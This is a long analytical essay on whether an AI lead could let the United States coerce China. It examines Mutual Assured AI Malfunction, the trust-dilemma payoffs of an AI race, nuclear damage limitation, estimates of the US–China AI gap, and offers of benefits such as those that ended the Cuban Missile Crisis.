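Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this kind of fear. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence because the rival might succeed and dominate everyone else, or might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, including itself. Sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centers. They argue that no great power would make a bid for dominance if every such bid led to sabotage.

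Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that states tie the threat to an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. They think sabotage is feasible because data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. MAIM is mainly a strategy for states that are behind in AI. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason to use it than China, since Russia can't compete in AI.

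Such a threat would be deterrence before the research began and compellence afterward, but companies can hand over their research to AI gradually, so there may be no clear moment when one becomes the other. If a state races anyway, Hendrycks and Khoja plan to escalate in steps, showing more determination with each act of sabotage, which is clearly compellence. They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, which was brute force and didn't get Iran to promise to stop enriching uranium.

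*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raised what is probably the most serious problem. Stopping an AI program harms a state about as much as having it sabotaged, because the state loses the program either way. If the loss from complying (*L*) equals the harm from punishment (*H*), the earlier inequality for assurance, *L* < (*m* − *q*)*H*, requires *m* − *q* to be greater than 1, which is impossible for two probabilities. The target then does better to continue and hope that the sabotage fails or never comes.

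Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its data centers, and the threat might steer it toward less dangerous methods. The second point answers the objection better. A rival that only has to keep people in charge of its AI research would lose much less by complying than if saboteurs wrecked its program, so a believable threat could be enough. MAIM therefore looks more workable for enforcing limits on a program than for ending one. The saboteur could also threaten something worse than the loss of the program, but this would bring back the risk of a wider war.

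Other critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that MAIM lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats often work. For example, nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. This answer is partly reasonable, but unlike a government that attacks a power grid, a company that automates a bit more of its research each month may not know it is doing something hostile.

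AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government could miss a bid for dominance, or mistake normal work for one and sabotage it needlessly. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence would carry this danger, and that inspections and regular talks would reduce it. They are right that MAIM didn't create the problem, but a mistaken intelligence report does more harm if governments have already agreed that a report of a bid for dominance justifies an attack.

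Rehman and colleagues also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja regard them as self-defense, because they see a state that seeks total dominance as the one behaving coercively. The two groups disagree about who is to blame, but even a justified threat can be coercive, and its target will probably resent it whether or not it is justified.

Delaney's estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work. He gives a 70 percent chance that China expects disempowerment, a 60 percent chance that, if so, it sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. These are one analyst's guesses, and they depend on one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. Delaney also expects China to offer limits on its own AI in return, because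 attacking American data centers while expanding its own would probably provoke escalation.

Some of the critics want to make governments less afraid instead of making threats more effective. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. If a state expected to survive coming second, it would have less reason to race or to attack the leader.

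### Why the case for racing implies a risk of war

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the usual argument for an American race to superintelligence also count against it. The first is that superintelligence would give its first developer a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder can secure the outcomes it wants and keep that position indefinitely. The second is that governments are rational and understand this. A rational Chinese government that understood it would see the American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack the project before completion, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, if it thought it could keep the war limited.

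They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would be visible in its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American models, the United States loses its lead, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

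The same problem affects plans to coerce China. Chinese leaders will take threats based on an AI lead most seriously if they believe the lead is about to become decisive, but this belief is also their strongest reason to act first. If they don't believe it, both war and a major concession are less likely.

Katzke and Futerman don't show that war is likely, because they only assume that superintelligence would be decisive. They cite a war game in which players who were falling behind regularly went to war, but players don't face the consequences of a real war.

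They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9, so each state needs to be only about 11 percent confident that the other will hold back.

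This encouraging result depends on the low value assigned to winning the race alone, which reflects the dangers of war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home. If winning alone were worth 9, each side would hold back only if it were more than 50 percent confident that the other would too. If it were worth 11, each would race whatever it expected the other to do. A government might well put the value that high if it was sure that it could control its own superintelligence and that nobody would attack before the system was finished.

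## How large an AI margin would be enough to compel?

In the invented example, the leading state will accept a 25 percent risk of disaster to get its way, and a rival told to dismantle its AI program will accept an 82 percent risk to resist. A wider AI margin helps the leading state only if it changes the payoffs behind those figures. It could protect the leading state from the worst of a nuclear war, make the war worse for the rival, or leave the rival with less to gain by resisting.

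### How far the payoffs would have to move

Disaster costs the leading state 100 in the example. If better protection reduced that cost to *D*, its resolve would be

30/(20 + *D*),

since it gains 20 by winning and loses 10 by backing down. This reaches 0.82 when *D* is about 17, so the leading state would have to avoid five-sixths of the harm it now expects. If it couldn't protect itself at all, it would have to raise the rival's cost of disaster from 100 to more than 350. Doing some of each is less demanding. If the leading state halved its own harm and doubled the rival's, both would have a resolve of 0.43.

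A smaller demand lowers the threshold a lot. A rival that would lose 30 by complying, as it might with a cap on training runs, has a resolve of 0.36. The leading state then needs to reduce its own harm only from 100 to 62.5.

### Can a government be threatened with anything worse than its own end?

Making disaster three and a half times worse for the rival is probably impossible, because disaster in the example already means a nuclear strike. The American arsenal can destroy every large Chinese city today, and better AI would add little to that destruction.

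The problem is worse if the rival's leaders think submission would be as bad as disaster. Their resolve is then 1, and the leading state can match it only if it finds disaster no worse than backing down. In the example, the harm it would suffer in a disaster would have to fall from 100 to 10. A government that well protected would not need brinkmanship, because it could credibly threaten to start the war on purpose.

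Whether leaders consider anything worse than the end of their government depends on what they care about. A nuclear war would kill much of the population as well as end their rule, which still gives leaders who care about their country a reason to give in, but not those who care only about power. The less leaders care about their people, the harder it is to coerce them by threatening the population. Threatening the leaders' lives adds little if they expect to die in a nuclear war anyway.

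China's leaders probably fall in between. The Communist Party bases much of its claim to rule on having made China strong, so its leaders would presumably see the country's destruction as a further loss. That would keep their resolve below 1, though perhaps not far below.

### Four levels of margin

If the leading state can't make disaster much worse for the rival, it has to change the other payoffs. The table lists four levels of margin, from economic pressure to protection against nuclear retaliation. The last two columns apply Sechser and Fuhrmann's two conditions for a successful threat to each level. Nuclear weapons usually fail to meet these conditions.

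| Margin | Payoff that changes | Could the leading state take away the program itself? | Would carrying out the threat cost it little? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic pressure | Rival's *w* falls | No, though it can withhold chips | Usually |
| Cyber and conventional superiority | Rival's *w* falls | Partly | Only if the fighting stays limited |
| Ability to disable the program | Rival's *w* falls toward *s* | Mostly, for a while | Only if the rival doesn't retaliate |
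| Damage limitation | Leading state's *d* improves | No | Yes, if the protection works |

*Economic pressure* reduces what the rival gains by holding out, if it would continue after the crisis. To lower the rival's resolve from 0.82 to 0.25, the pressure would have to reduce *w* from 10 to about −73. The sanctions would then hurt almost as much as giving up the program.

Sanctions have rarely come close to compelling a nuclear-armed state. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but can do little to coerce it on issues it cares about. He thought cyber and information operations against nuclear powers had no better record.

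AI could produce larger economic gaps than any so far. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates what happens after one country takes an early lead in artificial general intelligence. In some simulations the lead fades as the technology spreads. In others it grows into extreme dominance, because using AI generates data that improves it and profits that pay for more infrastructure. This can happen even if AI never improves itself. But a country that falls far behind economically can still keep its missiles, as North Korea has. RAND also finds that the trailing country gains much more by acting while the gap is still small, which gives it a reason to resist early.

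### Cyber and conventional superiority

A leading state could use AI to win a limited battle or cripple part of the rival's economy with cyberattacks. Either would also lower *w* but leave the leading state exposed to the same nuclear retaliation as before.

The limited conventional success described in *Threading the Needle* requires the challenger to avoid unwanted escalation and to be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. To avoid escalation, the challenger must limit where it fights, what it attacks, how many forces it uses and how long the operation lasts. These limits make accidents less likely and reassure the target that the challenger isn't trying to overthrow its government. They also make the target less likely to respond by sending in more troops or fighting elsewhere.

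The United States can already retaliate. Avoiding escalation is harder, because the restraint it requires also makes the operation less likely to succeed. The target can make escalation even harder to avoid by threatening early nuclear use or by having its conventional and nuclear forces share bases and communications. *Threading the Needle* therefore predicts that good opportunities will be rare.

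AI could help a challenger stay within the limits on size and duration, since better intelligence and faster planning might let a small force finish in hours. But it can't do much about geography when the targets are data centers on the rival's own territory. The leading state could instead stop ships carrying chips to the rival. This is less likely to cause a nuclear war but leaves the existing program running, so the safest operations may also put the least pressure on the program.

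### Where coercion becomes brute force

The ability to *disable the program directly* would meet Sechser and Fuhrmann's first condition better than nuclear weapons usually do, because a state that only wants to stop an AI program doesn't need to keep the data centers working.

Suppose a cyberattack would disable the rival's program with probability *b*. If the rival holds out and the attack fails, it gains 10 as before. If the attack works, it loses 80, the same as if it had complied. Its payoff from holding out is then

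*w* = 10 − 90*b*.

At *b* = 0.5 its resolve is still 0.69. It falls below the leading state's 0.25 only when *b* passes about 93 percent.

If its AI margin made success certain, the leading state could shut down the rival's data centers whatever the rival decided. Coercion would then largely have become brute force, and the rival's resolve would matter only for what it did afterward. Keeping the program stopped would still require the rival's cooperation.

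Without that cooperation, the leading state's attacks would have to keep succeeding. If each attack independently had a 93 percent chance of working, five in a row would all work only about 70 percent of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because the rival would learn from each attack and fix the weakness it exploited. To keep the program shut for years, the leading state would need to threaten further attacks if work resumed, and the success of those threats would again depend on the rival's resolve.

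The second condition is harder to meet. A rival that lost its program in an afternoon might expect its missiles to be targeted next. It couldn't get the program back by retaliating, but in the example it has already lost 80 and would lose only 20 more in a disaster. The leading state couldn't safely assume that the rival would accept the loss.

### How much protection is enough?

*Damage limitation* means reducing the harm an enemy's retaliation could do. Only this level, of the four, directly reduces what the leading state would lose in a disaster. The leading state could destroy the rival's weapons before launch, disrupt the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles.

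According to the 80,000 Hours interview, most academics hold that destroying 90 percent of an enemy's arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. The American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy says that how much damage a country would accept is a political question, not a technological one. The podcast's summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), makes the academic point more strongly, saying that even a 95 percent effective first strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged.

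In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) put China's arsenal at roughly 600 warheads, rising to around 1,500 by 2035. A strike that destroyed 95 percent would leave 30 warheads today and 75 in 2035. Some of China's warheads can't reach the United States, but the survivors would probably include many on submarines and mobile launchers, which are the hardest to find.

The effect of this on the leading state's resolve depends on how harm grows with the number of warheads. If 600 warheads would do 100 units of harm and each did an equal share, 30 would do only 5, and the leading state would find disaster less bad than backing down. But the first warheads would presumably hit the largest cities and so do more than an equal share of the harm. If harm instead grew with the square root of the number of warheads, four times as many would do twice the harm.

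| Share destroyed or intercepted | Warheads left of 600 | Leading state's *R* | Warheads left of 1,500 | Leading state's *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 0.58 | 150 | 0.43 |
| 95% | 30 | 0.71 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 99% | 6 | 1.00 | 15 | 0.84 |

On this assumption, the leading state could let about 17 warheads through and still compel a rival with a resolve of 0.82. It would have to stop 97.2 percent of China's warheads today and 98.9 percent of its larger arsenal in 2035. Stopping 95 percent is therefore too little in either year, and stopping 99 percent is just enough in 2035. China can raise the requirement by building more warheads.

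The same assumption is more favorable to the damage-limitation school when the demand is moderate. To get a cap on training runs, the leading state would need to stop only about 61 percent of the 600 warheads. That would still leave 234, which an American president might not consider much better than 600. If ten warheads seemed about as bad as 600, partial protection would add almost nothing to the leading state's resolve. The two schools disagree largely about how much worse 600 warheads would seem than a smaller number.

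The leading state would also have to trust its estimate. Suppose a strike would normally leave 6 warheads, but would leave 300 if some part of it failed. On the square-root assumption, 6 warheads would do 10 units of harm and 300 would do 71. The average stays below the threshold of about 17 only if the chance of failure is under 11 percent. Nobody could check this beforehand, because the leading state can't rehearse an attack on the rival's real submarines and networks. The protection would also have to work in a crisis, when the rival would probably have moved its launchers and sent its submarines to sea.

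### Could AI find and destroy enough of the arsenal?

AI could plausibly help with every part of the task. It could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites to follow submarines, or search satellite images for mobile launchers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that drones could watch launchers and underwater sensors detect submarines passing through narrow straits.

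Winter-Levy and Lalwani think these improvements will probably not be enough. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. The attacker would have to find every submarine at about the same time as the launchers on land. A single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, although China's submarines carry fewer missiles than America's.

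Many countermeasures are also cheap. A government can protect its forces without equally good AI by hanging netting over roads, building decoy launchers or playing recordings of submarines underwater. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that AI may help the side hiding weapons as much as the side looking for them, for instance by inserting fake images into an enemy's satellite feed.

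Cyberattacks on command networks are the least predictable threat. They might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to find more launchers, but bunkers 700 meters underground would survive a direct nuclear hit. Cutting communications doesn't guarantee the attacker's safety, because British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders to retaliate if the government has been destroyed.

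In missile defense, attackers can add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal as large as Russia's.

Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could reverse this cost advantage. He thinks disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A state with a large AI lead could then afford satellites that spot submarines by radar and laser, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also use much smaller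 warheads. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order one.

Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold saving is incomplete. He uses the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, manufacturing and material costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. He does show that some components are expensive mainly because of design and testing. A device that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. It is unclear how many components are like this.

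Even a tenfold cut in the cost of missile interceptors might not be enough to compel a rival. Pimpale illustrates the current problem with a $10 million interceptor for each $1 million missile, then imagines the interceptor costing $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

Faster research could produce methods that neither side of this debate has considered. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, so that a decade would bring a century's worth of advances. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, but at ten times the pace,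 20 years of progress would take two.

Protection good enough to make a rival dismantle its program therefore looks unlikely in the next few years, though nobody can rule it out for the 2030s. Partial protection is more plausible and could help an American government press a moderate demand. It could also make Beijing resist harder out of a growing fear of domination, as in the earlier example.

### Would this amount to a decisive strategic advantage?

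Even a successful first strike wouldn't be enough to give the leading state a *decisive strategic advantage*, because the state would still have to stop its rival from rebuilding its weapons and AI program. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban but lost to both. The United States also had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for a few years but didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from getting its own. He attributes this partly to public opinion and a wish to avoid another war.

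These precedents weaken the assumption that better technology automatically brings political control. They are less useful for judging what superintelligence could do, since the United States never had machines that could replace most of its soldiers, officials and scientists. A leading state with such machines might occupy or govern a defeated rival more effectively than past armies could, but it would first need to neutralize the rival's nuclear weapons.

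### Making nuclear threats automatic

A government could make some nuclear threats more believable even without any protection against retaliation. It might connect its weapons to a computer that would launch them if the enemy crossed a stated line. The payoffs would stay the same, but the government could no longer back down at the last moment.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to such a threat by surveying more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that a computer would launch the attack automatically, and the rest read that people would control it. When the launch was automated, members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe Russia would launch, and members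 of parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down.

The effect was modest, and the parliamentarians didn't on average find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that some backed down because they were less sure what a computer would do. In a real crisis, the threatening government would also have to prove that the system existed, which is difficult because revealing the code would expose weaknesses.

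Automating nuclear retaliation would do little to favor the side with the AI margin, because it doesn't require frontier AI. The Soviet Union built a partly automated retaliation system during the Cold War. The weaker side may have more reason to automate, because it fears losing its leaders and communications in a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly expects governments to take fewer dangerous risks with AI when they are confident they could retaliate. A leading state that threatened China's ability to retaliate might therefore push Beijing to drop its informal understanding with Washington against automating nuclear decisions, which would make a war harder for either government to stop.

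### The current gap between the United States and China

Most recent estimates put Chinese models between four and nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published in late November, reports that the gap may be as large as nine months.

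Analysts disagree about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports an American government finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening, but it notes that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* cites a British government study that put the best Chinese open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) four to seven months behind, down from an estimated six to ten months for most of 2025.

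The gap can look almost negligible when measured by test scores. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford's AI Index found the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March 2026. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in that conclusion, just as the American government has an interest in showing that its export controls work. But a 3 percent difference in scores may take several months to close, so estimates of the gap in scores and in months can both be right.

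Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September, as newer models came out.

None of these figures measures how well either country could find a submarine or shut down a data center. A lead of several months matters militarily only if the leading state can turn it into working forces before the rival responds. Winter-Levy likewise thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI progress becomes an advantage compared with how fast the threatened state adapts.

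A simple comparison shows how demanding this is. Let *B* be the time the leading state needs to build a disarming force once its AI is good enough, *g* the AI gap, and *c* the time the rival needs to protect itself after its own AI reaches that level. The leading state gets a window of opportunity only if

*B* < *g* + *c*.

Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that *B* would be two to five years. With a nine-month lead, the rival would have 15 to 51 months to protect itself after catching up. If the lead grew to 24 months, the top of the range Anthropic considers attainable, the rival would have zero to 36 months. It could also start building decoys and extra launchers without waiting for better AI.

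This probably understates the American advantage, because a rival with equally good models might have far fewer chips to run them on. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China would then have fewer AI systems working on countermeasures, which would lengthen *c*. Much faster research would also make each month of lead more valuable. At ten times the present pace, nine months would bring as much progress as seven and a half years do now, though factories and rocket launches probably wouldn't speed up nearly as much.

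On public evidence, the current AI gap lets the United States apply economic pressure and may help its cyber operations. No public evidence suggests that the United States could reliably disable China's whole program or protect American cities from retaliation. Secret capabilities could change this judgment.

### Would the rival recognize the margin in time?

A rival will give in to superior force only if its leaders know it exists. In 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles that revealed the first Soviet nuclear test, but some senior American officials still doubted the evidence. The Modern War Institute essay points out that nothing comparable would reveal the first superintelligence. Even its developers might take time to realize what they had built.

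Some parts of an AI margin would be easy to see, while others would be almost invisible. Beijing could watch the United States launch thousands of radar satellites and interceptors, and would have years to respond. But a better program for analyzing satellite images might suddenly locate most of China's mobile launchers without any new equipment. Pruet and colleagues also raise the possibility of major discoveries inside a data center that outsiders can't observe.

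To use a hidden capability for coercion, the leading state would have to demonstrate it. It could shut down one data center for an hour, or tell Beijing where a particular submarine was. But China could then repair its network or change how it moved its submarines. The demonstration might also prove too little, since locating one submarine doesn't show that the leading state can locate them all. Or it could persuade Chinese leaders that they had to act before their remaining forces became vulnerable.

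Beijing would also need to judge what American leaders believed about their own protection. A president who wrongly trusted an AI system's estimate would press just as hard as one whose system worked. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that people often overestimate a technology when it is new, which makes this mistake more likely. If Chinese leaders knew the estimate was wrong, they would have good reason to think they could retaliate, and so to refuse the American demand, while the president would not know how much danger the country was in.

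## Does offering benefits work where threats fail?

In the invented example, the rival resists because it would lose 80 by dismantling its AI program. Its resolve is therefore 0.82, against the leading state's 0.25. The leading state could try to reduce that loss by offering a benefit that the rival receives only if it complies. If the benefit is worth *v* to the rival, submitting is worth −80 + *v*, and the rival's resolve falls to

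*R* = (90 − *v*)/110.

This drops below 0.25 once *v* exceeds 62.5. Without a threat behind the offer, the rival could decline and keep the status quo, which is worth 0, so the benefit would have to be worth more than 80.

The threat therefore reduces the benefit the leading state must offer for compliance by 17.5. That is only about a fifth of the benefit needed to get the rival to dismantle its program. For a cap on training runs, which would mean a loss of 30 for the rival, the same threat reduces the necessary offer by more than half, from 30 to 12.5. But a threat can also make the rival more afraid of what will follow if it complies. If the threat raised the rival's expected loss from a cap to more than 47.5, the leading state would have to offer more than if it had made no threat.

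These figures assume that the leading state loses nothing by providing the benefit. If it loses 10, it gains only 10 by winning instead of 20. Its resolve then falls to 0.18, and the benefit must be worth more than 70 to the rival. If it loses 20, the required value is 79, so the threat barely reduces the benefit it must offer. The leading state should therefore look for something that the rival values highly and that it can give up with little loss to itself. The rival will also discount any offer by the chance that the leading state won't honor it.

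### How promises differ from threats

Political scientists call rewards for compliance "positive sanctions". Baldwin, in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), complained that his colleagues had written much about punishment and very little about reward. He argued that the two work differently, mainly because a threat tends to take more resources when it fails and a promise when it succeeds. A government that doubts whether its threat is frightening enough can make a bigger one and expect to use nothing extra if it works. A government with the same doubt about a promise is tempted to promise less, because it will have to deliver the reward if the other side accepts. Governments may therefore threaten too much and offer too little.

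A government that threatens has to plan for refusal, while one that promises has to plan for compliance. A leading state that had only threatened its rival might have bombers ready but no inspectors to send if the rival agreed. Baldwin also expected threats to provoke fear and resistance, and to make the target less cooperative on other issues, at the time and for years afterward. He offered these ideas mostly as hypotheses, and thought it unjustified to assume that threats generally work better.

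James Davis argued in *Threats and Promises* (2000) that promises work better on a government that fears losing something, and threats on one that sees a chance to gain. He drew on psychological research and on German diplomacy before the First World War. His argument favors an offer if Beijing wants frontier AI mainly because it fears American domination, though a threat may work better if it hopes to dominate others. Since a government can have both motives, outsiders may not be able to tell which matters more.

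In *The Logic of Positive Engagement* (2011), Miroslav Nincic distinguished two ways an offer can work. In an exchange, the target still wants the policy but gives it up because the reward is worth more. In what he called the catalytic model, engagement gradually changes the target's politics until it no longer wants the policy. Trade might, for instance, strengthen officials who prefer stability to confrontation. Such change takes years, so the catalytic model is of little use for stopping a training run that will finish in three months.

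### How often offers succeed

Comparing the success rates of threats and offers is difficult even with good data. A government that successfully deters another never has to carry out its threat, so nobody may notice the success, whereas a government whose offer succeeds has to deliver the reward. Baldwin also reasoned that governments turn to promises when their prospects are poor, because a promise that fails requires little of them. If so, offers would look less effective than they are, because governments would have used them in the hardest cases.

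Offering benefits to North Korea delayed its nuclear program for years, which threats alone had not done, but didn't end it. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the country's reactor at Yongbyon and sought UN sanctions. That October, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. The freeze lasted about eight years, until the deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

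Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union without facing a threat of attack. In return it received reactor fuel, debt relief, American aid and security assurances. However, Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine was giving up less than a working arsenal of that size. It also expected diplomatic isolation if it refused.

The United States and China have traded concessions after hurting each other. In an October 2025 truce, Washington lowered tariffs, while Beijing bought more American farm products and eased its export controls on rare earths, which high-tech manufacturers need. CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実* reports that the two presidents extended the deal in September 2026, and cites an estimate that rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 75 percent below their level before the controls.

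Much of what each side offered in that truce was an end to a punishment. Baldwin thought Schelling had blurred the distinction between threats and promises by calling a punishment that continues until the target complies a "threat". On his account, the coercer uses the punishment to make a later promise attractive. Pulling a thorn out of someone's foot is a reward, even if the person pulling it out also put it there. If he is right, many successes that coercion theorists credit to threats were partly due to offers.

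### The settlement of the Cuban Missile Crisis

The best-known combination of a threat and an offer ended the Cuban Missile Crisis. By late October 1962, American ships had surrounded Cuba, and the United States was preparing for air strikes and an invasion. On October 26, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev privately suggested that he would withdraw his missiles if President Kennedy promised not to invade the island. The next day he publicly added the condition that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

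Kennedy publicly accepted the first condition. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be removed in four or five months, provided Moscow kept this secret. He also said Washington needed an answer the next day. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles from Cuba on October 28, and the last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

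Khrushchev probably gained more from each concession than Kennedy lost by making it. Khrushchev had sent the missiles partly to protect Fidel Castro's government, which Cuban exiles backed by the United States had tried to overthrow in 1961. The pledge not to invade gave Cuba some protection without the missiles, so it removed part of the reason for keeping them. In making the pledge, Kennedy gave up an invasion that he was reluctant to order.

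The Jupiter missiles were nearly obsolete, and submarines could replace them. Trading them openly would still have been risky, because America's allies might have concluded that the United States would bargain away their defenses under pressure. Keeping the trade secret reduced that risk but made the concession less useful to Khrushchev, who couldn't tell his critics what he had won.

The secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey may not have been necessary. According to the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, Khrushchev had already decided to accept the public terms when he learned of it. The public pledge not to invade Cuba would probably not have been enough without the danger of war, since Khrushchev had been installing the missiles quickly and in secret until Kennedy confronted him. The secret offer became widely known only in the late 1980s. Until then, many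 people treated the crisis as a victory for firmness alone, which probably made threats look more effective than they had been.

The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis was easier than a deal over AI would be, because the Soviet Union didn't need missiles in Cuba to survive. Castro's government was in much more danger, and Khrushchev settled without consulting him. Castro was furious and refused to admit inspectors. A government told to dismantle its own AI program would have Castro's fears, but it would have the power to reject the deal, which he lacked.

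### Three offers over AI

A leading state could offer its rival a share of the benefits of advanced AI, protection from attack, or limits that bind both sides. Only the limits would stop the leading state from becoming steadily more powerful than its rival.

| Offer | What the rival gets | Does it answer a fear for survival? | Does it leave the rival dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benefits | Medicines, economic growth, access to AI systems | Hardly | Yes, for anything the leading state can cut off |
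| Protection from attack | A promise to leave its government, territory and nuclear forces alone | Partly | Yes, on the leading state's restraint |
| Limits on both sides | A leading state that stops pulling ahead | Mostly | Much less |

The difference matters even for modest demands. In the earlier example, a rival that saw a 40 percent chance of being dominated after it complied had a resolve of 0.47. Shared benefits that did not reduce this fear would have to be worth more than 24.5. An offer that lowered the chance of domination to below about 9 percent would have the same effect without any other benefit.

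Some shared benefits make the rival more dependent on the leading state than others. The leading state could cut off access to an AI model in minutes, but it can't take back knowledge of how to make a new drug. Benefits that can't be withdrawn are therefore safer for the rival, but they give the leading state less influence over whether the rival keeps complying. Shared benefits would also be worth less as the rival caught up and could produce them itself.

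China's leaders evidently understand this kind of dependence, because they offer other countries a way out of it. The Daily Jagran reports that Xi has promised to help developing countries build their AI capabilities. He has also proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, as an alternative to costly or proprietary Western systems. Relying on American AI would be risky for China, and also embarrassing after warning other countries against it.

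*Protection from attack* is easy for the leading state to offer if it never planned to attack. The leading state could strengthen the offer by limiting its missile interceptors or its tracking of submarines, so that the rival could rely on its own arsenal as well as on a promise. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on missile defenses in 1972 for a similar reason. But a rival with a secure arsenal could still fear economic domination, or the use of much better AI to interfere in its politics.

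*Limits on both sides* would reduce those fears too, because the leading state would no longer be pulling further ahead. But the leading state would also lose something by accepting them. If it loses 10, its resolve falls to 0.18, the same as that of a rival with no fear of domination. The limits alone would then not quite be enough, and the leading state would have to add a small benefit.

How much the leading state would give up by offering mutual limits depends on what it thinks of its own AI. A president who expected superintelligence to bring safety and wealth would be giving up a lot, while one who feared losing control of it would be giving up little or nothing.

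### The deals that have been proposed

Aschenbrenner's plan in Situational Awareness combines the first two offers. Once an American victory was clear, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. He thinks China would have no better option, and he wants to make the offer partly to avoid a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage American AI. He rejects mutual limits during a close race because either side could secretly break them and a lead of a few months might be decisive.

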